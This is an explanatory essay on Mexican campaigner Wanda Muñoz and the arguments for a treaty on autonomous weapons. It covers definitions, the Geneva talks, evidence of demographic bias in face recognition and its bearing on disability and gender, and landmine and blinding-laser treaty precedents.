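# Wanda Muñoz on autonomous weapons, human rights and gender

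## Wanda Muñoz's career and the debate over autonomous weapons

Wanda Muñoz Jaime is a Mexican consultant on disability rights, gender equality and assistance to people injured in war. She also campaigns for an international treaty on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets by themselves once a person has activated them. She came to the subject through work on landmines and cluster munitions. In a 2020 interview with the Nobel Women's Initiative, founded by women who had won the Nobel Peace Prize, she called it "unacceptable" to let a machine decide whether someone lives or dies. In *Los riesgos de las armas autónomas*, Muñoz and Díaz (2020) asked the states of Latin America and the Caribbean to prohibit fully autonomous weapons through a new treaty and national laws. In *80th session of the United Nations General Assembly, First Committee* (2025), Stop Killer Robots, the coalition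 she campaigns with, called for a treaty to "prohibit and regulate" these weapons and expressed particular concern about those that escape meaningful human control and those that target people.

The debate began a few years before Muñoz joined it. Philip Alston, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, raised the subject before the General Assembly in 2010. His successor, Christof Heyns, reported on "lethal autonomous robotics" in 2013, and governments began informal talks in Geneva in 2014.

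### From mine survivors to autonomous weapons

Muñoz says she began her work in about 2005. She first helped people with disabilities obtain their rights, particularly people injured by anti-personnel mines and other explosive weapons. She told the Nobel Women's Initiative that she turned to disarmament because she kept meeting injured women and children who had never been combatants. Her first disarmament work was on implementing the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty.

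By 2007 Muñoz was a victim assistance project officer in France for Handicap International, the charity now called Humanity and Inclusion. Victim assistance is the treaty duty to provide medical care, rehabilitation and social and economic support to people harmed by a weapon. States were then negotiating a ban on cluster munitions, containers that scatter small bombs, many of which fail to explode and stay on the ground. Muñoz and her colleague Wendy Batson ran a month of online discussion and a one-day workshop in Paris for people who worked with survivors in countries such as Cambodia, Iraq, Tajikistan and Uganda. They wrote up the results in Humanity and Inclusion's *Recommendations for the Victim Assistance Provisions in a Treaty Banning Cluster Munitions* (2007), which called for assistance to have its own treaty article, for the word "victim" to cover families and communities as well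 as the injured, and for no discrimination between cluster munition survivors and other people with disabilities.

The Convention on Cluster Munitions, adopted in 2008, has such an article. According to the Cluster Munition Monitor (2019), it was the first multilateral treaty to make assisting the victims of a specific weapon a formal obligation. It is hard to tell how much of this came from the Paris workshop, since many organisations were pressing for similar provisions. The Nobel Women's Initiative credits Muñoz with contributing to the provisions, which seems about right.

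She continued this work for the next decade. She was a main contributor to Hottentot's *Victim assistance in the context of mines and explosive remnants of war* (2014), a policy paper written for Handicap International. Two years later, while working as a consultant in Gabon, she took part in a consultation on bombing and shelling in towns. The organisers thanked her in Humanity and Inclusion's *Victim Assistance in the Context of the Use of Explosive Weapons* (2016) for her "constant support" in preparing the consultation.

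Muñoz began working on autonomous weapons in 2017, according to *Wanda Muñoz*, an undated profile in the directory of the A+ Alliance, a feminist network on AI. She was first interested in how such weapons fit with international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, and later took up broader questions about AI and human rights. She also continued her earlier work, helping to develop RED-LAT, a Latin American network of survivors' associations that grew out of a seminar in Bogotá in July 2019 and has member organisations in eight countries, from Guatemala to Chile.

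Muñoz came to the weapons campaign through SEHLAC, the Human Security Network in Latin America and the Caribbean. SEHLAC brings together human rights professionals and representatives of civil society organisations who work for humanitarian disarmament, the banning or limiting of weapons because of the harm they do to people. Much of its work is lobbying and briefing. In April 2024, for instance, its coordinator María Pía Devoto joined a meeting of Paraguayan state institutions by video to explain the debate on autonomous weapons, according to the digital rights group TEDIC (2024).

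SEHLAC belongs to Stop Killer Robots, the international coalition of civil society groups that campaigns for a treaty. Muñoz and Díaz date the coalition's founding to 2012, while Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Ethical Considerations to UNGA meeting on autonomous weapons systems* (2025) dates it to 2013. Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International were among the founders. The coalition had 160 members in 66 countries in June 2020 and more than 270 in over 70 countries by 2025.

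*Activismo en la cuestión de los SAALs*, an undated collection of testimonies by Latin American activists, includes Muñoz's own account of her campaign work. (SAALs is the Spanish acronym for lethal autonomous weapon systems.) She describes lobbying Mexico's foreign ministry, diplomats and legislators, exchanging ideas with AI researchers, writing explanatory material, and giving talks to students, whom she asks to think about the companies they will later work for. She also belonged to a working group meant to keep Stop Killer Robots from reproducing racism, sexism and ableism in its own ranks. (Ableism is a value system that treats certain typical features of body and mind as essential to a life of value.) She joined the campaign partly because she objects to machines deciding who dies, but she also wants public money to go to schools and health care instead of arms, and fears that rich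 countries will develop more weapons to attack poor ones.

### How survivors' accounts led to a gender analysis

In the 2020 interview, Muñoz traced her interest in gender to conversations with women who had survived mines and other weapons, especially women with disabilities. She told the Nobel Women's Initiative that both men and women had lost limbs and livelihoods, but that some of the women's husbands had then left them to raise the children alone while they still needed medical care, psychological help and an income. Muñoz said these women faced discrimination because they were poor, were victims of war, had disabilities and were women. Indigenous women and women of African descent faced even more discrimination.

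This is a practitioner's recollection without figures, so it cannot show how common abandonment was, but it does illustrate how the analysis works. Two people can suffer the same injury from the same mine and go on to live very different lives, a difference that a count of casualties by weapon would miss. This way of looking at harm is usually called intersectionality, the study of how grounds of discrimination such as gender, race and disability combine to produce distinct harms. The legal theorist Kimberlé Crenshaw introduced the term in 1989. Muñoz and Batson were already taking something of this approach in 2007, when they asked for specific measures to give women, children and displaced people full access to services.

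Muñoz makes two claims when she applies this approach to autonomous weapons. The first is that biased technology would put some groups in more danger than others. The second concerns what she calls toxic masculinity. She says that men hold the power and the weapons, and that societies with more weapons see more violence against women. She cited no study for the second claim in the interview, and the argument would apply to rifles as much as to autonomous weapons.

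### What Muñoz does now

According to her A+ Alliance profile, Muñoz has twenty years of experience, so the profile would date from around 2025 if it counts from the same year she does. It describes her as a consultant on gender equality and inclusion in AI, autonomous weapons and disability rights who has advised the Canadian organisations CEIMIA and Mila and spoken on panels for bodies including the Mexican Senate, the Austrian foreign ministry and the UN Security Council. In 2020, Mexico's foreign ministry nominated her as an expert to the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental initiative on responsible AI.

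Her recent publications lean towards civilian AI. With eight co-authors, she wrote *Hacia una política de inteligencia artificial centrada en los derechos humanos* (Ricaurte, Cortés et al., 2024), a set of proposals for Mexican policy published in August 2024. The latest dated trace of her work appears to be in the OECD's *Hacia igualdad sustantiva* (2025), a June 2025 report whose acknowledgements list her, under the Feminist AI Research Network, among the people who first proposed the project. It is unclear whether she still spends much of her time on weapons in 2026.

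### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Her fullest treatment of the subject in English is *The risks of autonomous weapons* (2023), an article she wrote with Mariana Díaz Figueroa, Anderson Henao Orozco and Jesús Martínez, a survivor of an anti-personnel mine. The article uses the International Committee of the Red Cross's definition of an autonomous weapon system as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. A person activates the system, which then triggers a strike when information from its sensors matches a generalised "target profile", the set of readings it treats as a target. The user therefore does not choose or even know the specific target, and does not know exactly when or where the strike will come.

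A missile-defence battery is the easiest example. Fuentes (2026), in *La máquina ante el umbral de la muerte*, points out that defensive systems able to intercept missiles without a human decision for each shot have existed for decades. An officer switches the battery on, and its radar scans the sky for anything that fits a target profile, such as any object above a certain speed on a course towards the protected area. When a reading fits, the battery fires. The officer knew this might happen but did not choose that missile at that moment. The definition does not require artificial intelligence, so a crude sensor with a crude profile would qualify.

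Few people object to shooting down missiles in this way. There is more dispute when the profile describes people, and that is no longer hypothetical. According to Semafor, Ukraine killed Russian soldiers with AI-powered drones as early as 2024.

A remotely piloted drone differs from an autonomous weapon, even when the two look identical from the ground. The drone's pilot may be a continent away, but watches the video, chooses the target and decides when to fire. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to Convention on Conventional Weapons GGE Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023) draws the distinction by whether the weapon picks its targets "based on sensor processing rather than human inputs", so the pilot's distance does not matter.

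Software that only recommends targets also falls outside the definition. It may analyse intelligence and list buildings or people to attack, but a person has to approve each strike. The distinction is less clear when that person approves a hundred recommendations in an hour, with no time to check any of them, because the approval is then only a formality. Radio Santa Fe's *La ONU alerta sobre el riesgo de una guerra dirigida por máquinas* (2026) reported comments made in October 2026 by Robin Geiss, who directs the UN's institute for disarmament research. Geiss sees the danger not only in fully autonomous killer robots but also in AI's part in almost every stage of military operations. Since 2023, governments have begun to treat that wider use as a separate subject, according to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute.

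Muñoz has not always used the Red Cross definition. In 2020 she and Díaz defined autonomous weapons as those that could select and attack targets without *meaningful human control*, which makes the objection to these weapons part of their definition. A ban on all autonomous weapons would cover the missile battery under the Red Cross definition, but might not under the 2020 one if the crew understands the battery well and supervises it closely. A treaty using the broader Red Cross definition could have much the same effect by prohibiting some autonomous weapons and regulating others.

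### The rules at stake

Two rules of international humanitarian law come up constantly in this debate. Distinction requires the parties to a conflict to tell civilians from combatants at all times. Proportionality prohibits attacks expected to cause civilian deaths, injuries or property damage that would be excessive relative to the anticipated military advantage. Attackers have to weigh these two unlike things beforehand, with incomplete information.

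In the interview with the Nobel Women's Initiative, Muñoz described proportionality more loosely, as requiring that an attack be as small as its military objective allows. That is closer to the separate principle of military necessity. A strike could use the least force needed to achieve its objective and still be disproportionate if the objective did not justify the civilian deaths. Muñoz and Díaz distinguish the two principles in their 2020 paper.

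She told the same interviewer that no one can program a machine to respect these principles, which are meant for humans and not robots. This argument is distinct from her moral one, and the two face different objections. If the problem is that machines cannot comply, better machines might solve it; Semafor cites a roboticist who argues that robots would be more discriminate in their killing than frightened soldiers. If it is wrong for a machine to make the decision at all, its accuracy is irrelevant, and an opponent has to dispute the moral premise directly. A philosopher whom Semafor also cites does so, on the ground that robots would spare young men and women "the moral burden" of war. Muñoz holds both positions but relies more on the moral one, since she adds that no robot, however advanced, can understand what it means to take a human life.

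The campaign's answer to both worries is meaningful human control, which requires a person to understand, decide on and answer for each use of force. The drone pilot can meet this standard, but the person who hurriedly approves recommendations probably does not, despite pressing the button. Muñoz and Díaz describe a gradual loss of control, in which growing autonomy moves people further in time and space from the choice of targets until automated processes replace human decisions. Taken literally, "each use of force" would also rule out the missile battery, whose crew does not decide on individual shots, so a treaty has to specify how much supervision is enough.

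### The talks in Geneva

States have tried to do this through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts particular weapons. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 and created a Group of Governmental Experts for this purpose in 2016. Despite its name, the group consists of national delegations. It cannot adopt a treaty and reports to the CCW's member states. Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, describes the group's work in March 2026, near the end of a three-year mandate, when delegations discussed a "rolling text", a draft that changes from session to session. In *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Human Rights Watch welcomed the draft's combination of prohibitions and regulations that September.

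The CCW decides by consensus, which in practice means that a proposal passes only if no state objects. A single government can therefore stop a text that all the others support, so everyone drafts with the most reluctant delegation in mind. By September 2022, eight years into the talks, Díaz Figueroa and colleagues could find no clear step towards rules on autonomous weapons. Amnesty International's *More than 30 countries call for international legal controls on killer robots* (2023) described the talks as stalled and welcomed a decision by Latin American and Caribbean governments to work in other forums as well. According to Morales (2026), in *Robots asesinos sin líneas rojas*, the preliminary agreement of September 2026 on the definition of an autonomous weapon diluted the language on control. Consensus makes such dilution likely, but it also has an advantage, because the military powers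 building these weapons take part in the talks and a text that survived their objections would have their consent from the start.

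## How gender, race and disability bias could affect who is attacked

Muñoz bases her argument about bias on civilian software, such as programs that analyse faces, which make more mistakes about some people than about others. If armies build weapons with similar techniques, she argues, the people whom the software misreads most often will run the greatest risk of being attacked by mistake. She and Díaz made this argument in a 2020 paper for SEHLAC and developed it with Henao Orozco and Martínez in an article on disability, published online in 2022. In the article, the four writers concede that nobody had documented such bias in autonomous weapons, because no army had used them on a large scale. They still think it would be "intellectually dishonest" to claim that the bias found in civilian AI would not carry over. Their argument is by analogy, so much depends on how closely the civilian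 cases resemble a weapon choosing a target.

### What the face studies measured

Both publications rely on the same experiment. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial programs, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that guess from a photograph whether someone is a man or a woman. The researchers collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries so that both dark and light skin would be well represented. A dermatologist settled the skin types. The researchers then counted each program's mistakes for four groups.

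The figures that people usually quote are 0.8%, the highest error rate for lighter-skinned men, and 34.7%, the highest for darker-skinned women. With 1,000 people in each group, that means 8 mistakes about the men and 347 about the women. The two rates belong to different products, however, so it is better to compare the groups within each program:

| Mistakes per 1,000 people | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
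| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | 208 | 60 | 17 | 0 |
| Face++ | 345 | 7 | 60 | 8 |
| IBM | 347 | 120 | 71 | 3 |

All three programs were wrong most often about darker-skinned women. IBM's was wrong about 34.7% of them, compared with 20.3% of all women and 22.4% of all darker-skinned people. Checking sex and skin colour separately would have missed that higher rate, which illustrates why Muñoz insists on intersectionality.

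Muñoz told the Nobel Women's Initiative that the error rate for Black men was 19%, which is incorrect. The SEHLAC paper gives the same figure, citing a newspaper article. In *Gender Shades*, the rates for darker-skinned men are 0.7%, 6.0% and 12.0%. The closest figure is the 19.2-percentage-point gap between IBM's results for darker and lighter faces of both sexes, so someone may have confused the two. Her other figures, 1% and 35%, are fair roundings, and the 2022 article omits the 19%.

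A bigger problem is that the study tested programs that classify gender, not programs that identify people or select targets. A weapon that mistook a woman for a man would not necessarily mistake a civilian for a fighter. The mistake would matter if the target profile treated being an adult man as one sign of being a fighter, because the woman would then be more likely to match it. Muñoz and Díaz go from the error rates to the risk of attack without explaining this link.

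Newer evidence comes from a task closer to targeting. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) evaluated the software British police use to compare a suspect's picture with photographs of people they have arrested. The evaluation included 3,914 searches for people who were not in a test database of about 180,000 images, so any match was false. At one setting, the software returned a false match in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The rate was 0.4% for Black men and 9.9% for Black women.

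The SEHLAC paper also reports that face recognition misidentifies dark-skinned men and Asian people up to a hundred times more often than white men. This figure appears to come from a 2019 study of 189 algorithms by the US standards institute NIST. According to ID Tech Wire, the hundredfold difference held for "certain" algorithms, so it describes the worst algorithms rather than typical ones.

### Better data and its limits

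An engineer might argue that bias calls for better software rather than a treaty, and the British case partly supports this. When the National Physical Laboratory set the software to require a closer resemblance before reporting a match, the false matches disappeared for every group. But the software then found only 91.9% of the people who were in the database, instead of nearly all of them, and it missed Black people more often than white or Asian people. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) acknowledged the bias and announced a replacement. The Home Office says the new algorithm has accurate settings with no significant variation between demographic groups.

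But somebody has to choose the setting. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police forces successfully pressed to keep a biased version of the technology because a more accurate one gave them fewer potential suspects. A commander who wants more targets could easily make the same choice.

Data for war are also harder to get right than data for police photographs. When fighters wear no uniform, a target profile has to rely on indirect signs. *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI* (Bruun and Bo, 2025) gives the example of a system that treats prepaid phone cards as a sign of the enemy in a place where migrant workers also use them. More data about local people would reduce such mistakes, but collecting it would mean watching them more closely. SIPRI's *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance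 with International Humanitarian Law* (2025) points out that the number of people with disabilities may also rise during a conflict, so that a system trained beforehand no longer fits the population it is used on.

### Disability

Díaz Figueroa and colleagues give a more fundamental answer for disability, drawing on the AI researcher Meredith Whittaker and her co-authors. They argue that data sets sort people into fixed categories, and that disability does not fit such categories, however many there are. Two wheelchair users may move differently, and one person may walk in the morning and need a wheelchair by evening. This seems right, and it makes disability a harder case than skin colour, where engineers can at least balance the photographs and measure the result. However, it does not follow that the errors must remain large.

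In a December 2021 report, Gerard Quinn, then the UN's special rapporteur on the rights of persons with disabilities, doubted whether AI-directed weapons could make the "nuanced determination" of whether an assistive device makes its user a threat. A wheelchair changes a person's height, speed and outline, and surrounds them with metal. If the developers trained the software on examples of civilians who were nearly all on foot, it might classify a wheelchair user as a vehicle or as someone carrying equipment.

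SIPRI describes the opposite error, in which software trained without examples of wheelchair users fails to detect them. A weapon searching for people to attack might then not target them. But if a commander uses the software to estimate how many civilians are near a target, the count will omit them, and a strike that would otherwise look disproportionate may go ahead.

Some disabled people may also be unable to perceive a warning or respond to it as expected. A deaf person will not hear an order to stop, and may not hear the first sounds of an attack that alert others to take cover. A blind person cannot see a warning light. Someone with an intellectual disability may not understand the order, and someone with a psychosocial disability may shout, move suddenly or fail to respond, any of which a weapon might classify as hostile. The article also lists faces, fingerprints and voices that biometric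 systems cannot read. It cites people whom banks refused an account for this reason, although a weapon is unlikely to rely on fingerprints.

These problems can combine, so a remedy for one may not help someone who faces several. The article's example is an indigenous woman with a hearing impairment who needs to communicate in her own sign language. Suppose that an armed system guarding a road calls out in Spanish for people to halt, and she does not hear it. A written sign might help a deaf person who reads Spanish, but perhaps not her. When she raises her hands to sign, the software has to classify the movement as speech, surrender or a threat. Even if its developers had included sign language, they would probably have used the national one. However, her gender plays no part in this scenario, which also requires a weapon that gives warnings. The example therefore fits border control and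 policing better than most combat, where a drone might dive without warning on whatever matches its target profile.

### Soldiers, police and accountability

A human guard could make all of these mistakes, as Díaz Figueroa and colleagues show. They cite a case that Human Rights Watch recorded in Cameroon, where soldiers from an elite battalion shot a 43-year-old man with intellectual and hearing impairments because he did not answer their questions. They also cite a report on Israel's 2014 operation in Gaza, in which 23 people with disabilities died, partly because telephone and leaflet warnings reached them less well than they reached other people. They argue that weapons with biased software would go to institutions that already kill disabled people disproportionately.

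Their Colombian example fits less well because the soldiers involved made no recognition errors. During the country's internal conflict, they murdered civilians and presented them as fighters killed in combat. Colombians call these killings "false positives", a name unrelated to the statistical term. The Special Jurisdiction for Peace, the tribunal for crimes of the conflict, puts the possible number at 6,402. A university study found deaf people and people with intellectual disabilities, epilepsy and bipolar disorder among the dead, but the tribunal's total does not show how many victims had disabilities. The soldiers deceived people with intellectual disabilities because they were easy to deceive, a motive that no machine would have. The case is still good evidence of how little an army can come to value disabled lives.

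The article cites a study for the Ruderman Family Foundation which found that people with disabilities make up 30% to 50% of those killed by police in the United States. That range is wide enough to call for caution, and the study drew on cases from 2013 to 2015 and examined media coverage. Muñoz and Díaz acknowledge that the country has no reliable national database. To show that the share is disproportionate, one would also need to know how many of the people police confront have disabilities.

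The authors argue that machines could make human bias worse, partly because of scale. One soldier's prejudice endangers the people that soldier meets, whereas a single program can repeat the same error in thousands of weapons. Acheson (2025), in *Presentation on the Legal and Humanitarian Implications of Bias in Military AI*, likewise told a UN side event that AI amplifies human bias as well as copying it. A shared program also has an advantage, because it can be tested and replaced if the results are bad, while nobody can put an army battalion through 3,914 controlled trials. But British police had been using their upgraded software since 2021 when the test results came out in December 2025, and in a war people would die during such a delay.

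The other part is that people can answer for what they do, but the article's own examples show that keeping a human in charge does not ensure that they will. In August 2021 a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The Air Force's inspector general called it an "honest mistake", and the Pentagon disciplined nobody. In Colombia, by the article's count, the tribunal had recognised only eleven people as criminally responsible by 2021. Díaz Figueroa and colleagues use these cases to show how rarely victims obtain justice.

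Muñoz and Díaz can still say that identifiable people chose the target in Kabul, and that the Pentagon could have punished them. An autonomous weapon might remove that possibility. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, whom they quote, calls this the accountability gap and argues that operators, commanders, programmers and manufacturers would all be likely to escape liability. The operator would not have picked the victim, and the programmer may have written the code years earlier for a different place. Muñoz and Díaz add that a machine-learning system may be unable to produce an explanation for its attack. A treaty could narrow the gap by making whoever activates the weapon answerable for the consequences, but it would also mean punishing some people for attacks they could not have foreseen, which criminal courts are rightly reluctant to do.

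### Whether autonomous weapons could spare civilians

If the roboticist whom Semafor cites is right about frightened soldiers, a biased weapon might still kill fewer civilians than soldiers do, even in the groups it harms most. Suppose, using invented figures, that soldiers wrongly shoot 10 in every 1,000 civilians they encounter, whoever they are, while a machine wrongly shoots 6 in 1,000 wheelchair users and 2 in 1,000 other civilians. The machine would be three times as dangerous to wheelchair users as to others, but wheelchair users would still be safer with it than with the soldiers. Unequal error rates alone therefore cannot settle whether a biased weapon would be more dangerous to a group than soldiers are.

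Muñoz and Díaz accept that autonomous weapons might reduce military deaths by keeping soldiers away from the fighting. They expect civilians in the attacked country to suffer instead, because nobody would be there to weigh the circumstances, and because leaders who risk fewer of their own troops may start wars more readily. They note that at least 82% of the people killed in Colombia's conflict between 1958 and 2018 were civilians. Supporters of autonomous weapons could equally cite that figure, since humans did the killing.

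Face recognition gives the roboticist some support. Policing Insight reports that human observers make far more mistakes than algorithms at the same tasks. According to POST, the British parliament's science office, 2,067 of the 2,077 alerts from London's live face recognition in 2024–25 were correct. But those cameras compare faces with a list of wanted people drawn up by officers. A weapon looking for unknown fighters has the harder task of inferring from appearance and behaviour who is a fighter, so the cameras' accuracy is little evidence of how well the weapon would do.

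Bruun and Bo sensibly suggest confining autonomous weapons to situations that do not depend on judging human activity or characteristics, such as attacks on clearly identifiable military objects where there are no civilians. In those situations, the claim that machines would be more careful is most believable, and bias is least likely to cause harm.

### Masculinity, weapons and violence against women

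Muñoz's feminist critique extends beyond software errors to toxic masculinity, which she and Díaz define as social expectations of men that lead to harmful behaviour, such as taking risks, dominating others and refusing help. Following earlier work by Acheson, they argue that the supposed need for ever more weapons grows out of these expectations and reinforces them, by making violence a legitimate way to show strength. Men suffer as well, and Muñoz and Díaz cite figures from Rio de Janeiro, where young men were 24 times as likely as women to die from armed violence.

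The paper's main evidence for a link between weapons and violence against women comes from Mexico, and it cites no comparative study. Killings of women with firearms rose there by 200% in the home and by 500% in public places between 2007 and 2018. Gun killings of men also rose steeply in those years, as the government fought the drug cartels, so the trend alone is not enough to tell the effect of available guns from that of the wider violence.

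An argument about guns may not apply to autonomous weapons, because a pistol kept at home endangers the woman who lives there in a way that a missile battery does not. Muñoz and Díaz expect this objection and reply that weapons do not stay with armies. They cite a 2019 statement by Mexico's foreign minister that 2.2% of the arms sold in the United States end up in Mexico. Their reply is quite plausible for small armed drones, which gangs or violent partners could one day buy, but much less so for large military systems.

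Gender bias in targeting may fall most heavily on civilian men. SIPRI gives the example of software that learns to associate groups of armed young men with the enemy and so mistakes hunters, or men firing into the air at a celebration, for fighters. Muñoz's approach can explain this, since the belief that young men are dangerous is an idea about masculinity. Her own examples, however, are mostly about women. She and Díaz also worry about people who do not look, dress or speak as a programmer expects of a man or a woman. They think LGBTI+ people would very probably face greater risks, but acknowledge that researchers have studied this less than bias based on skin colour.

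Governments have taken up the technical part of this critique more readily than the rest. According to SIPRI, several states, including Mexico and Germany, have jointly warned that data-based systems "reproduce existing inequalities". *Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), a chapter in an Oxford handbook on women and international law, asks which humans are meant to exercise meaningful human control and concludes that feminist critiques have yet to permeate the negotiations.

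### Whether biased error makes a weapon indiscriminate

Díaz Figueroa and colleagues conclude from the argument about bias that weapons that cannot recognise people with disabilities and other marginalised groups may be "indiscriminate by nature", like anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. According to SIPRI, an attack is legally indiscriminate if it is not directed at a specific military objective, uses a weapon that cannot be directed at one, or uses a weapon whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires.

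A mine fails this test fairly clearly, because it explodes under whoever steps on it. A biased weapon might wrongly attack 1% of civilians who don't use wheelchairs and 20% of those who do. Among 1,000 civilians, 100 of them wheelchair users, it would attack 20 of the wheelchair users and 9 of the others. That is appalling for wheelchair users, but the weapon still distinguishes most civilians from fighters, and the test sets no maximum error rate and no rule for how errors are distributed. Bias alone therefore probably does not make a weapon indiscriminate by nature. A weapon with a target profile so crude that it matched any human shape would be much more like a mine.

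Particular attacks are easier to challenge. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military and must take constant care to spare civilians. A commander who knew about the 20% and released the weapon beside a rehabilitation hospital would find it very hard to show that they had done either. Bruun and Bo write that the duty of care arguably covers the whole diversity of the civilian population, which would make checking for bias a legal obligation.

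The law also prohibits "adverse distinction", or discrimination on grounds such as race, religion and sex, and Quinn considers the rule broad enough to include disability. It clearly protects people held by a party to the conflict, such as prisoners. Bruun and Bo say it is unsettled whether the rule also governs the choice of targets, though some commentators think it does. Human Rights Watch proposes a new rule that would avoid this uncertainty by prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people. In a statement to the Geneva talks ahead of their November 2026 review conference, it cited algorithmic bias and the loss of human dignity among its reasons.

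## The case for a treaty: landmine precedents, Latin America and the United Nations

States need a forum to negotiate a new rule, and Muñoz's ideas about forums come from the treaties on mines and cluster munitions. Díaz Figueroa and colleagues argue that survivors did much to bring about both treaties. They quote John Borrie, who wrote a history of the cluster munition talks for the UN's disarmament research institute and thought survivors had an "especially powerful effect on even the most hardened and cynical delegates". They also cite Human Rights Watch, which credits survivors with skilful lobbying on provisions including the duty to assist victims and an absolute ban.

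According to the article, survivors lobbied foreign ministries, promoted regional conferences on the human and economic cost of the weapons, and worked on the wording about victim assistance. This account draws on Martínez's experience of both campaigns and Muñoz's experience of the second. People who took part in a successful campaign may overrate their share in it, but the cluster munition treaty does contain the provision on victim assistance they asked for.

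They also learned that willing states can leave a deadlocked forum. In 1996 CCW states tightened the rules on mines without banning them, so Canada invited interested governments to negotiate elsewhere, and they had a treaty by September 1997. Norway did much the same for cluster munitions after CCW states failed to agree on negotiations in 2006, and states adopted that treaty in May 2008. No single government could veto either text. In *Expert Panel on the Social and Humanitarian Impact of Autonomous Weapons*, a 2023 speech in Costa Rica, Docherty noted that such processes can produce strong treaties in 15 months or less.

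The CCW's December 2021 review conference made this route look attractive. According to Stop Killer Robots, a minority including the United States and Russia used the consensus rule to block negotiations. The conference agreed only to ten days of meetings in 2022 to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". By the following September, Muñoz and her co-authors wrote that it "seems impossible" that the CCW would produce a treaty, and they urged committed states to start again in another forum.

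### How far the comparison holds

Mines and cluster munitions had already injured many people when governments banned them, so delegates could ask survivors how they were hurt. Few people can say with any confidence that an autonomous weapon injured them. Díaz Figueroa and colleagues concede this difference and reply that the experience of survivors and people with disabilities is relevant to every subject. That is a good reason to invite them, but it does not supply the missing evidence of injuries from autonomous weapons.

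The authors could have made more of how a mine works. An anti-personnel mine is arguably the crudest autonomous weapon. Somebody arms it and leaves, without knowing who will later press on it hard enough to set it off, or when. Martínez survived one, so he knows something about being attacked by a device that nobody is operating. A diplomat who thinks of autonomous weapons as science fiction might learn from him.

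A more serious difficulty is that the major military powers, the United States, Russia and China, have joined neither treaty. Docherty replies that a binding treaty can still influence states outside it, and even armed groups, by stigmatizing the weapon. This is plausible for mines, which most armies could give up without losing much. But the major powers are investing heavily in autonomous weapons, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether they were complying, since a software change could make a remotely piloted drone autonomous.

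The mine ban has also proved less durable than it looked in 2022. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, gave notice in 2025 that they were leaving it, and Lithuania left the cluster munition treaty the same year. The Indian news site ThePrint attributes the withdrawals from the mine treaty to Russian threats. Most members have stayed, so the norm has not collapsed. But these governments had accepted the humanitarian case for years and changed their minds when they felt threatened by a neighbour outside the treaty. A treaty on autonomous weapons would face the same pressure from the start.

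### Blinding lasers

The CCW has its own precedent, which in some ways fits better. In 1995 its members adopted a protocol prohibiting the use and transfer of laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. Armies had not yet deployed such weapons widely, so there was no large population of victims to persuade members to act. The United States, Russia and China all joined. The protocol is good evidence that states can ban a weapon in advance and by consensus, with the military powers taking part.

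However, those powers gave up little by accepting the protocol. It covers only weapons with one purpose and leaves armies free to use lasers for measuring distances, guiding bombs and disabling optical equipment, even if someone is blinded incidentally. Autonomy is a way of operating many kinds of weapon, so a general prohibition would require armies to give up far more. A narrower ban on autonomous weapons that target people would be more like the laser protocol, because it would still allow missile defence. It would still be much harder to persuade states to accept it in 2026, when armies fighting in Ukraine want drones that can find soldiers without a radio link to a pilot.

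The two precedents support different parts of Muñoz's case. The laser ban shows that governments can prohibit a weapon before it causes casualties, and the mine and cluster munition treaties show that some governments can act before others agree. No earlier treaty did both for a weapon that the major powers wanted as much as they want autonomous weapons.

### The "premature" objection

Díaz Figueroa and colleagues write that governments including Australia, South Korea, the United States, the United Kingdom and Russia have argued that a treaty would be premature because nobody yet knows what autonomous weapons will do. They reply that the effects of remote warfare, in which a country attacks from a distance with few or no troops on the ground, are already known and allow reasonable predictions.

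Their main evidence is a study of Yemen by Baraa Shiban and Camilla Molyneux. Survivors of remote attacks said that drones appeared often and unpredictably, and that they lived in permanent fear of being hit. They said frustration and apathy had driven some people to suicide. Mothers reported that young children suffered from insomnia, depression and anxiety. Some children had stopped going to school, and others went only because their families forced them. Women said the stress had made miscarriages more common.

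The four writers conclude that autonomous weapons would probably do at least as much damage to mental health. They assume that people with disabilities, especially intellectual or psychosocial ones, suffer at least as much as others, but acknowledge that the Yemen study did not examine this. They also acknowledge they cannot know whether any of the weapons in Yemen were fully autonomous.

How far the inference from Yemen to autonomous weapons holds depends on what causes the harm. It seems sound if people are afraid because a strike can come at any moment for reasons they cannot work out. Removing the pilot would not ease that fear and could make it worse. A family under a piloted drone can at least try to guess what its operator is looking for, but even the user of an autonomous weapon may not know who will be struck.

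The Yemen evidence is much weaker as an argument about autonomy itself. Showing that autonomy adds to the harm would require comparing people living under piloted drones with people living under autonomous ones, and the Yemen study describes no such comparison. It also doesn't show how often a machine would choose the wrong person. More recent figures have the same problem. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reports a UN finding that drones caused 80% of civilian deaths in Sudan this year, but adds that humans remain in control of these weapons, if very remotely. A treaty that banned autonomous weapons but not piloted drones might have saved few of those people. Taken at face value, the evidence from Yemen and Sudan supports restricting drone warfare in general, which is a larger demand than Muñoz and her co-authors make.

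The objection has weakened because autonomous weapons have begun to appear. In June 2026 the International Committee of the Red Cross's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) called them "already a reality". Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) gives Ukraine as an example. A more cautious Associated Press report, carried by ABC News as *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), still cites activists who say that drones able to strike independently have been used in some instances, though without a widespread rollout.

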